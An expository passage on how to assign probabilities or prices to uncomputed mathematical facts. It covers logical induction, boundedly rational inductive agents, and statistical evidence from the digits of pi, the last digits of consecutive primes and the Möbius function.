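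Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences holds, and their tickets cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10. Such trades make the prices of related sentences more consistent with each other. If exactly one of ten sentences is true, as with the ten possible values of a digit, their prices on day n add up to nearly $1 once n is large enough.

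A program can compute a logical inductor. The construction gives every trader a series of limited budgets and pools all their trades, with smaller weights for traders further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the pool can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars however the sentences turn out, so the pool's total gain stays below $1. The earlier construction of stochastic sequences also pooled gamblers, but it chose the entries to defeat them, whereas this one chooses the prices because the facts are fixed.

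Requiring each trader's strategy to be continuous guarantees that suitable prices exist even for a sentence like "today's price of this ticket is below 50 cents". A trader who buys at some prices and sells at others must then do nothing at some price in between. Vovk and Shafer had put the same restriction on bets against weather that does the opposite of what was forecast.

### Pseudorandom lists of sentences

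To define randomness for a market, Garrabrant and colleagues use weights in place of selection rules. Each sentence φi gets a weight wi between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A weight of 1 picks the sentence, 0 skips it, and a fraction picks it in part. A polynomial-time program writes the formulas for the weights, which may depend continuously on the market's prices up to that day. With xi = 1 if φi is true and 0 if it is false, the list is **pseudorandom** with frequency p if

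(w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn) / (w1 + ... + wn)

approaches p for all such weights.

The learning theorem states that if a polynomial-time program can write out a pseudorandom list of decidable sentences, the price of φn on day n approaches p. To see why, suppose that p is 10% but the price keeps dropping to 8 cents. A trader buys one ticket at 8 cents, waits until the prover settles it, and then buys another. These purchases are a selection from the list, so about a tenth of the tickets pay $1. After 1,000 tickets the trader has spent $80 and collected about $100. The trader's loss never exceeds a fixed sum, so this trader would exploit the market.

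If every sentence on the list is true, p is 1 under any weights. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches $1 as n grows, no matter how much later the sentence is proved.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem in their abstract with "the nth digit of pi is a 7". This list of sentences fails the condition, just as it failed n³-stochasticity, because a trader has time to compute the nth digit. Their main example in the text is safer because it uses the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, whose usual version takes the values 3, 7 and 61 and then a number with too many digits to write out in the known universe.

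The condition is also stricter than the traders' polynomial time limit suggests. The market may run far longer than its traders, and they can learn from its prices what it has computed. This is why Garrabrant and colleagues describe the lists as pseudorandom to reasoners with the same running time as the logical inductor. Whether a list meets the condition might therefore depend on which market sets the prices.

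### Answers that arrive late

Some lists have no limiting frequency of true sentences, yet a single price for all their tickets still seems right. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each cluster has its own remote digit of pi, and every sentence in the cluster asserts that this digit is even. Each cluster contains about 90% of all the sentences up to its end. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the list so far is true, and if it is odd, at most about 10% is. The share of true sentences therefore never settles, but someone who cannot compute the digits should still price every ticket at 50 cents.

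*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) had studied the same difficulty with coins. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times and the third 100 times, and learns how each coin fell only after making all the predictions for it. Under the Brier score, a sensible forecaster always gives heads a probability of 50% and loses 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" who always gives heads a probability of 100% loses 0 per prediction if the coin fell heads and 1 if it fell tails.

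If the latest coin falls heads, the gambler's average penalty per prediction is at most about 0.1, and the sensible forecaster's is 0.25. The gambler therefore looks better after about half the coins, no matter how badly the earlier ones went. If a second gambler always says tails, no forecaster can keep its average penalty close to that of the best of the three. Giving later predictions less weight does not help in general, because the clusters can grow even faster.

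The remedy is to count a prediction only if the answer to the previous counted prediction has already arrived, so that each coin counts once. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor built an algorithm, EvOp, that compares forecasters on such subsequences, and only where their predictions differ by a set amount. If EvOp's pool contains a forecaster that is optimal on a subsequence, EvOp's penalties there converge to that forecaster's. But EvOp learns extremely slowly. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes about 100 tosses, and the hundredth coin alone accounts for 10⁹⁹ predictions.

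*Logical Induction* adapts this remedy. Let f(n) be a later day than n, given by a formula that is easy enough to compute. Weights are **f-patient** if the total weight on the sentences from n to f(n) never exceeds some constant. If f(n) is late enough for the answer to φn to have arrived, a patient selection has only a limited number of undecided tickets at any time. Now let each sentence have its own probability pi, which may depend on the market's prices. The list is **varied pseudorandom** if there is some f such that

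(w1(p1 − x1) + ... + wn(pn − xn)) / (w1 + ... + wn)

approaches zero for all f-patient weights of the kind described above. For such lists, the price of φn on day n gets ever closer to pn. This is Dawid's calibration condition with patient selection rules, and it gives 50% for the clusters, provided nobody can predict the digits of pi that determine them.

Traders have to be patient because their losses must stay bounded. A trader who thinks 45 cents is too low a price might buy every ticket in the tenth cluster, which has a billion sentences. If the digit is odd, they lose $450 million, and they could lose ten times as much on the next cluster. A trader who holds at most one undecided ticket at a time can profit from the low price safely.

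The theorem gives no such protection to the seller of those tickets. Selling the tenth cluster at 50 cents a ticket brings in $500 million, and the seller then owes either $1 billion or nothing. The price is right on average over many clusters, but one cluster could bankrupt the seller.

### No deadline

The theorems describe only what happens in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore price a 9 at 91 cents and each other digit at one cent every day for a billion days and still meet the definition.

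There is also no computable function that gives, for every theorem and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a function would let a program decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do in general. The program would search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof approaches a limit below $1.

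Gödel expected the probability of the statement about zeros in pi to converge to 1 with more checking. In a logical inductor, it converges to 1 only if the axioms prove the statement, because of the limit below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof that no computable method can guarantee the convergence Gödel expected for all such statements while meeting some other modest requirements.

The pseudorandomness of the list is an assumption that nobody has proved for the digits of pi at remote positions. The market does not rely on it, because if some efficient pattern predicts the digits, traders will find it and prices will adjust. Other results need no assumption about randomness. For any list of decidable sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out, and any allowed weights, the average difference between price and truth returns to near zero infinitely often. It converges to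 zero if the selection is sparse enough for a fast program to compute each answer before the next prediction.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) also objects that the method makes no use of the logical connection between "7 has this property" and "some number has this property", and that it takes the axioms as given without explaining why anyone should believe them. Neither objection much affects tickets on single digits, since ordinary arithmetic settles those, but both matter more for general statements like Gödel's.

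### Are uncomputed facts chance events?

The price of 10 cents for a 7 would be right for a fair ten-sided die, but researchers disagree about whether a theory should treat a calculation like a die. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe someone who is asked whether a number is prime. The person wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and wins $1 for saying "pass".

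Halpern and Pass represent the person's uncertainty by a probability distribution over states of the world, some of them mathematically impossible. The states can differ in whether the number is prime, how long a program takes to run and what it prints. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) later wrote in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that they need the impossible states to represent a limited agent's beliefs, which may be mistaken.

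This approach can put a value on help with a calculation. Suppose a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits and contains a valuable secret. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so the hint has no value under the usual theory of information. But the hint cuts the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, and Halpern and Pass can count that as a gain.

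*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it a "fallacy" to treat the outputs of deterministic computations as random events. It says that logical inductors avoid this, while earlier models, such as Halpern, Pass and Seeman's, tend to confuse uncertainty with randomness. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already admitted in 1991 that their own theory treated computations "as if they were stochastic experiments", and that their results therefore had only a heuristic basis.

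The charge seems unfair to Halpern and colleagues, who use probabilities to describe the agent's beliefs, not the arithmetic. A better complaint is that their model allows the agent to hold any beliefs. They suggest that many people would pass on all but simple numbers, which is the best choice for someone who thinks the chances are even. But only about 3.7% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰, the range in their example, are prime. If the number is drawn at random, answering "not prime" wins about $925 on average. The model does not favour the person who knows this over the person who passes.

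A logical inductor constrains the beliefs themselves. Someone who treated "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is odd" as independent coin tosses would give both together a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The right value is 0.1, because 7 is odd, and a logical inductor's probabilities come to reflect such connections. On a pseudorandom list, however, the probability it gives each sentence converges to that of a biased coin. The two theories differ in how they connect facts and where their probabilities come from, and much less in whether a single uncomputed fact should be treated like a coin toss.

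Treating a calculation as random is sometimes provably harmless. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If pseudorandom generators exist, quicksort must run nearly as fast with their output as with real coin tosses, because a noticeable difference in speed would be an efficient test for telling the two apart.

ARCHES also acknowledges that the theory of logical induction gives neither an estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task nor an upper bound on what a reasoner with given resources can do. This gap matters more to anyone who has to answer soon.

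### Work since 2016

Later research clarified why the traders need a time limit. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves that no computable forecaster can compete with all the others. For any candidate, there is a contrary sequence like Dawid's on which its expected error is at least 1/3 at every step, while another program predicts the same sequence perfectly. But a computable master forecaster can compete with all the primitive recursive forecasters, the class that Church suggested in 1940, because a program can list and pool them. A program can do the same with polynomial-time traders.

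In their survey of embedded agency, Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt to define ideal learning for mathematics without regard to the computation required, as Ray Solomonoff's theory of the 1960s did for observations. Logical induction also does not specify how an agent should act on its probabilities or which questions it should consider first. The 2023 theory of boundedly rational inductive agents addresses how to act.

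Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem, and proposes using it for programs that can read each other's code and must choose whether to cooperate. One known design cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will. When the length of proofs is limited, its search has only two possible results, a proof or no proof. A logical inductor could instead give a probability that the other program will cooperate while the search continues.

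The other program's action is an uncomputed fact, so the proposal fits the theory well. But the theorems are about infinite sequences of such facts. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent once has to act on a single probability, and the theory guarantees nothing about that probability at the time the program uses it.

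## 2023: choosing between a sure payoff and an uncomputed digit

People usually want a probability for an uncomputed fact because they have something to decide. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent by its choices and the resulting rewards, without requiring it to state probabilities. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian theory, the agent should work out the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory under which an agent who cannot predict the digit better than a coin toss should take the 0.6.

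The agent in their theory faces an endless series of choices. In each round it sees a finite list of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims only for the highest reward in the current round. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given, which matters later, when a reward depends on the agent's own choice.

### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent has to consider every efficiently computable hypothesis, meaning one that takes at most a constant times g(t) steps in round t, for some chosen limit g.

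A **boundedly rational inductive agent** meets two requirements. The first is that it does not overestimate. If e_t is its estimate in round t and r_t is its reward, then the average

((e1 − r1) + ... + (eT − rT)) / T

must eventually stay below any positive number, however small.

The other requirement concerns the hypotheses that the agent rejects. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this infinitely often only if it keeps testing the hypothesis, by taking the option the hypothesis recommends, and the hypothesis's record falls towards minus infinity as the rejections continue. The record is the total reward in these tests minus the total promised.

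Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the agent can't judge hypotheses by their average rewards alone. In a simple example, the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number, while a rival recommends the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2. The rival never does better on the same list, but it will have the higher average if the agent tests it mainly on lists with large numbers and tests the other hypothesis on lists without them. Comparing each reward with the promise for that round corrects for this.

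### The repeated bet

In round t of the main example, the options are a sure amount x_t and the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. In round 100, the digit is at about the 10^30th place, and nobody knows how to compute it within the limit of t³ steps, which is a million for that round.

Suppose the sure amount x_t is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds. Always taking the sure amount earns 0.45 on average, and always taking the digit earns 0.5 if half of these digits are ones. An agent who cannot predict the digits does best by taking the digit in odd rounds and the sure amount in even rounds, which earns 0.55.

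The ban on overestimating does not by itself lead to this policy. An agent could satisfy the ban by always taking the digit and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1, since its estimates and rewards would both average 0.5.

We now add the hypothesis that always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x_t. Every test pays what it promised, so its record stays at zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x_t. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.45 on average, which it could still do by always taking the sure amount.

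Next, add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. An agent that kept estimating 0.3 in odd rounds would reject this hypothesis infinitely often, so it would have to keep testing it. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, half the tests pay 1, and the record rises by an average of 0.01 per test, reaching about +10,000 after a million tests. The agent must therefore eventually stop rejecting the hypothesis, and from then on its estimates are at least 0.49. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. But a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit loses about 0.4 per test, so the agent can keep rejecting that hypothesis as long as it still tests it occasionally.

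In the limit, then, the agent's estimates are at least 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds, and it must earn at least their average, 0.55. Without predicting the digits, it can earn that much only by taking the digit when x_t is 0.3 and the sure amount when x_t is 0.6, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. It therefore chooses as if the probability of a one were 1/2, though it never has to state that probability. As with logical induction, the example rests on the unproved assumption that the digits at these positions are unpredictable.

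### An auction among hypotheses

A program can meet both requirements by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a poor one can eventually bid enough to be tested again. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) compares both this theory and logical induction to the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that nobody can reliably beat market prices.

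One allowance that works gives 1/(t · i²) to hypothesis number i in round t. The total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. But learning can be extremely slow. If the first hypothesis to favour the digit is number 100 on the list, it needs more than 10^1300 rounds to accumulate the 0.3 it must outbid. With √t in place of t, it would need only about 2.3 million rounds, but the limit on overestimation would be looser.

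The agent must be slower than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could run the agent's program, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but could never test it. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

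### Random payoffs

Oesterheld and colleagues generalise the example by defining when a sequence of payoffs y1, y2, ... is random with means μ1, μ2, .... Let S be any infinite set of rounds for which a program can decide whether t belongs to S in O(h(t)) time, using the information available in round t. The payoffs are **O(h(t))-boundedly von Mises–Wald–Church random** if, for every such S, the average of y_t − μ_t over the rounds in S up to T approaches zero as T grows. The paper's printed formula has the sum instead of the average, a condition that even fair coin tosses would fail, but the proof uses the average.

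Their theorem concerns an agent that runs in O(h(t)) time and considers all efficiently computable hypotheses. Suppose one option in each round has payoffs that are random in this sense, with means μ_t, over the rounds where the agent takes it. Suppose also that an efficient program can compute these means. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the means. The proof repeats the argument about the promise of 0.49, using a hypothesis that promises slightly less than μ_t.

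If the payoffs are zeros and ones, the mean is always p, and there is no time limit, the new definition is essentially Church's condition. It also allows other payoffs and means that vary from round to round, as Dawid's calibration test did. And it lets selection rules use outside information, such as an option description that happens to reveal the trillionth digit of pi.

The theorem uses the agent's own schedule of tests as the selection rule, so the payoffs must be random for rules with the agent's running time, not just for the faster hypotheses. Suppose the sure amount is always 0.3, and the agent can compute the digits but the hypotheses cannot. The agent could then test the hypotheses that favour the digit only in rounds where the digit is 0. Their records would fall without limit, and the agent could keep taking 0.3 in nearly every round while meeting both requirements. The theorem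 does not apply to this agent, because the digits it takes are all zeros and so are not random for its schedule of tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that researchers generally consider this kind of randomness weak. Ville's objection matters little here, however, because no reward exceeds 1 and the theory uses only average rewards. If a bias shrinks to zero, the average loss per round of an agent that misses it also shrinks to zero, even though a gambler who varies the stakes could get rich from that bias.

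### Payoffs that depend on the agent's own choice

A digit of pi stays the same whichever option the agent takes, but the value of the gamble in the Simplified Adversarial Offer depends on the agent's choice. The agent can take a sure 0.5 or the gamble, which is worth 1 if the agent's program takes the sure amount in that round and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the gamble therefore always gets 0.

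Logical omniscience leads to a contradiction here. If an omniscient agent knew it would take the sure amount, it would know the gamble was worth 1 and take the gamble instead. If it knew it would take the gamble, it would know the gamble was worth nothing and take the sure amount.

Frequencies do not help either, because how often the gamble is worth 1 depends on the agent's policy. If the agent always takes the sure amount, the gamble is worth 1 in every round. But if the agent valued the gamble by that frequency, it would start gambling, and the gamble would be worth 0 in those rounds. If the agent alternates between the options, the gamble is worth 1 in half the rounds, but a rule can select the rounds in which the agent gambles, and in all of those it is worth 0. The stochasticity standard therefore gives no probability on which to base the choice.

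The theory nevertheless recommends the sure 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 0.5 has a record of exactly zero, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.5 and earn that much on average. To do so, it must gamble in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. A hypothesis that recommends the gamble and promises 1 loses a full point per test, which justifies rejecting it. This reasoning uses only the rewards the agent received, not what the gamble would have paid in other rounds.

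Philosophers call problems of this kind Newcomb-like. Demski and Garrabrant observe that they seem to involve some part of the environment that behaves like the agent, such as a copy or a good simulation of it. In a version by Oesterheld and colleagues, option A pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes A, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. Yet an agent that always takes A earns 0.75, and one that always takes B earns 0.25.

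In theories of repeated choice, an agent's goal is often to minimise regret, the difference between its reward and what the best single option would have paid. Here the regret is p²/4, so an agent minimises it by always taking B, which earns the least. A boundedly rational inductive agent that does not randomise learns to take A, because it receives 0.75 whenever it does. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem, but taking A seems right for an agent that will face the same choice many times.

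Other learning methods can fail in such environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result that agents that learn a value for each action may never settle on the best policy. The 2026 paper studies agents that instead compare policies by their lowest expected payoff.

The theory is less definite when two of its agents play against each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both get 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each can guarantee 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both of them more than that, including constant cooperation. Cooperation can last if, whenever one agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the other also defects,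 so the payoff is lower than the hypothesis predicted. The theory therefore does not determine how often the agents cooperate, which depends on how they learn.

### A single open conjecture

Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory does not tell people what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) or how best to use ten hours of computing time on a given problem. They hold that no theory can. Their agent learns to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets only after many rounds, and need not do so at the start. They also leave open whether the requirements could be strengthened so that estimates for related questions are consistent with each other, as a logical inductor's prices eventually are.

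Repetition would not be enough for conjectures like Goldbach's, because the agent cannot learn until it receives its reward. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* notes that this theory's examples cover only questions that a finite computation can settle, since each bet has to pay out at a fixed time. It proposes a game for other questions. For Goldbach's conjecture, an opponent names a finite set of even numbers, and the ticket holder wins $1 if each is the sum of two primes. The ticket can pay out without a proof, but its price depends on whether anyone can find a counterexample. If the conjecture were false but every counterexample were out of reach, the ticket would still be worth nearly $1.

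## Digits of pi, primes and other real test cases

The examples about remote digits of pi all assume that nobody can predict such a digit without computing it. Oesterheld and colleagues say they do not know whether a program can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Mathematicians can prove that some sequences built for the purpose, such as Champernowne's, resist a given class of rules, but for sequences that people study for other reasons, most of the evidence comes from counting.

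### Counting the digits of pi

In 1853 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published 607 decimal places of pi after about two and a half years of calculating by hand. Samora's *The Afterlife of Pi* (2026) reports that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed a shortage of sevens in Shanks's digits. The table compares these digits with the first trillion, which Yasumasa Kanada's team in Tokyo computed in 2002.

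| Digit | Shanks's 607 places | First trillion places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 99,999,485,134 |
| 1 | 64 | 99,999,945,664 |
| 2 | 67 | 100,000,480,057 |
| 3 | 67 | 99,999,787,805 |
| 4 | 64 | 100,000,357,857 |
| 5 | 56 | 99,999,671,008 |
| 6 | 62 | 99,999,807,503 |
| 7 | 44 | 99,999,818,723 |
| 8 | 59 | 100,000,791,469 |
| 9 | 66 | 99,999,854,780 |

In 607 fair draws, each digit would appear 60.7 times on average, give or take about 7. Sevens would appear 44 times or fewer in only 1.2% of such samples, but at least one of the ten digits would be that rare in about 11%. The usual overall measure, chi-squared, is the sum of the squared gaps between each count and 60.7, divided by 60.7. It is 7.3 for Shanks's counts and averages 9 for fair draws, so his counts are slightly more even than usual. Some of the shortage of sevens came from a mistake that affected Shanks's digits from the 528th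 place on. The correct first 607 places contain 50 sevens.

In the first trillion decimal places of pi, the digit 7 appears 181,277 fewer times than the expected 100 billion. A typical gap for fair draws is about 300,000. Someone who bought a 10-cent ticket on 7 at every place, and won $1 each time a 7 appeared, would have spent $100 billion and had a net loss of $181,277. The chi-squared statistic for the counts of all ten digits is 15.0, which fair draws exceed about one time in eleven.

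In 2016 Peter Trueb computed 22.4 trillion decimal places of pi and counted how often each block of up to three digits appeared (pi2e.ch, 2016). Every block appeared about as often as expected in a random sequence. According to Plus, the known digits have passed every statistical test for randomness.

But counts of short blocks test only very weak selection rules, and only on the digits counted. If pi is normal, no finite automaton can find a bias in its digits. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, described normality as unproved in March, and the AI proofs that made headlines that autumn did not include it. Nobody has even shown that pi contains infinitely many sevens. If it does not, the limiting frequency of sevens is 0, and the right price for a ticket that pays if a remote digit is seven is zero. So nobody has proved that pi meets the standard even for the rule that picks every digit.

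### The cost of a distant digit

In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula, published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, that gives a digit of pi without the digits before it. It works in base 16, where each digit stands for four binary digits. Pi is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

(1/16^k) × (4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)).

Multiplying pi by 16^n moves its first n hexadecimal digits to the left of the point, so the next digit is the first one in the fractional part. The early terms then contain fractions such as 4 × 16^(n−k)/(8k+1), which can be enormous. But whole numbers don't affect the fractional part, so the program needs only the remainder of 16^(n−k) on division by 8k+1. Repeated squaring finds such remainders quickly, with six squarings and two other multiplications for 16^100. Terms with k above n shrink so fast that a few of them are usually enough.

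This method uses very little memory, but it still has to compute about n terms. In 2010 Tsz-Wo Sze of Yahoo used a formula of this kind to find that the two-quadrillionth binary digit of pi is 0. The calculation took 23 days on 1,000 computers, or about 500 years of single-processor time. At a cent per processor-hour, that would cost over $40,000, far more than the prize on any ticket discussed so far. Finding the 10^100th binary digit would mean computing about 10^100 fractions, each with over 300 squarings.

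A selection rule can therefore predict every binary digit of pi if its time limit is n times a few factors of log n, which is much less than the n³ steps considered earlier. With noticeably less time, no known rule predicts them better than guessing. Nobody knows an equally convenient formula for decimal digits, and the practical method is to compute every digit up to the one wanted.

### Last digits of consecutive primes

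Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and mathematicians proved long ago that each ending has limiting frequency 1/4. A seller therefore knows the limiting frequency, unlike with pi. But Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, found that knowing a prime's last digit helps a lot in predicting the next prime's. If successive endings were independent, each of the 16 possible pairs would occur about 6.25 million times among the first hundred million primes. The actual counts are as follows.

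| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

The rule "pick the prime after one that ends in 9" depends only on the previous prime, yet 32% of the primes it picks end in 1. Suppose a seller relies on the limiting frequency and charges 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next prime ends in 1. A customer who buys a ticket after every prime ending in 9 pays about $6.25 million and collects $7.99 million. A gambler who instead bets all their capital each time, divided among the four endings in the proportions of the last row, multiplies it by about 100 million in 1,000 bets.

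An older and better-known bias is much smaller. Among the first million primes, 500,170 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 499,829 leave a remainder of 1. Betting $1 at even odds on a remainder of 2 every time earns $341, compared with about $136,000 for betting that the remainder will differ from the previous prime's.

The gaps between primes are part of the explanation. The last digit repeats only when the gap is a multiple of 10, but the most common gap in this range is 6. If p is a prime above 3, then p + 6 is never divisible by 3, whereas p + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time. A gap of 6 after a prime ending in 1 gives a prime ending in 7. A later version of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) counts the primes up to 2^34 and finds that a prime ending in 1 is followed by one ending in 7 in 56.2 million cases, but by another ending in 1 in only 36.1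 million.

Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan conjecture that all 16 pairs become equally common in the limit. For primes up to x, their formula puts the share of primes ending in 1 whose successor also ends in 1 at about

¼ × (1 − (1.5 ln ln x + 0.34)/ln x).

At x = 10^12 the formula gives 20.2%. The actual share is 19.7%, up from 18.3% at 10^9. The formula does not reach 24% until x is around 10^91, or 24.9% until x has about 1,350 digits. There are more than 10^88 primes below 10^91, and someone who had bought a billion tickets a second since the Big Bang would have bought fewer than 10^27. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that Lemke Oliver checked the first 400 billion primes and that the bias evens out "at a snail's pace".

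If the conjecture is right, this rule doesn't count against the list of endings, because stochasticity depends only on frequencies in the limit. A price that loses money for longer than anyone could go on betting would then meet the standard, though it would fail one that required frequencies to settle as fast as they do for coin tosses.

The example is somewhat artificial because the rule sees only the primes' last digits, so the customer lacks information rather than computing time. Anyone who has the whole prime can find the next one quickly, even near 10^100, by testing the numbers after it.

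A seller who learns prices from past cases alone can also be misled. The conjecture predicts that a prime ending in 1 will eventually be followed more often by a prime ending in 3 than by one ending in 7. But the count for 7 is higher at every point from 41,231 to about 5.08 × 10^11, a range with nearly 20 billion primes. The count for 3 then moves ahead and stays ahead as far as Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan looked.

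### The Möbius function and the Riemann hypothesis

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is divisible by a square greater than 1. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(15) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. About 61% of the values are nonzero, and 1 and −1 are equally common in the limit, a fact equivalent to the prime number theorem of 1896.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on how fast the running sum M(x) = μ(1) + μ(2) + ... + μ(x) can grow: for every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that |M(x)| is at most C × x^(½ + ε) for all x. Sums of fair coin tosses, counted as 1 and −1, obey a bound of the same form. M(x) is 212 at a million and 62,366 at a trillion. Replacing each 1 and −1 in M(x) with a fair toss would typically give sums of about 780 and 780,000 in size.

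The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 (Basu and Sabin, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean code, developed with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Aaronson notes that the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The generalised hypothesis gives similar bounds for selections such as "every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7", and for counts of primes by their last digit.

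These theorems limit what someone can win with simple bets. A customer who stakes $1 at even odds on μ(n) = 1, for every n where the value is not 0, would be $62,366 ahead after the first trillion numbers. But the bounds cover only a few selection rules, and others do far better:

- A rule that factors n predicts μ(n) exactly. Trial division takes at most about a million steps for a 12-digit number, and faster methods exist.
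- A rule that uses a fast primality test to pick only primes finds −1 every time.
- A rule that has kept the earlier entries can look back. If m is odd, μ(2m) is the opposite of μ(m), and the same works for other primes that do not divide m. By trying only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors, the rule can predict 64% of the values that are not 0.

So the Möbius function fails the standard against very fast rules, even though its running sum stays as small as the Riemann hypothesis requires. μ(n) is harder to predict when n has no small factors, at least with published methods. But a proof that no fast program can predict it for such n would also prove P ≠ NP.

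In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that the size of the running sum, |M(x)|, never exceeds √x, which was true of every value anyone had computed. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a specific x at which it fails.

Peter Sarnak proposed a much broader class of tests in 2010. Each test uses a sequence of weights w1, w2, ... chosen without looking at μ, and μ passes if (w1μ(1) + ... + wnμ(n))/n tends to 0. Sarnak conjectured that μ passes for every bounded "deterministic" sequence of weights. For weights of 0 and 1, "deterministic" means that the number of different blocks of length m grows more slowly than any exponential in m. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has only two blocks of each length, while coin tosses produce all 2^m. When every weight is 1, the conjecture is the theorem that μ takes the values 1 and −1 equally often.

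Sarnak's condition limits how complicated the pattern of picks can be, whereas time-bounded stochasticity limits how long a rule can take to choose them. The factoring rule is quick enough for most time limits, but its picks form too complicated a pattern to count as deterministic. The primes do form a deterministic pattern, but they don't contradict the conjecture, because it divides the sum by n rather than by the number of picks, and primes become too rare to affect that average. A bettor who buys tickets only at primes would care about the average over the picks.

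### Cramér's model

None of these lists gives a seller a price that theory supports and that is safe in practice. Number theorists have long used a model instead, which needs no list. In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér treated each number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others.

For 10^100 + 267, this gives a probability of about 1 in 230 that the number is prime. The number is odd, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 115. If trial division finds no prime factor below 100, the estimate rises to about 1 in 28. A full test then shows that the number is prime, and the probability becomes 1. These are dynamic probabilities in Good's sense, but unlike in chess, the numbers come from the model.

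The assumption of independence is false, however. The model predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, although one of the two is always even. It also predicts about 2,594,000 pairs of primes that differ by 2 below a billion, when there are 3,424,506. G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood had already shown in 1923 how to correct such estimates, one prime at a time:

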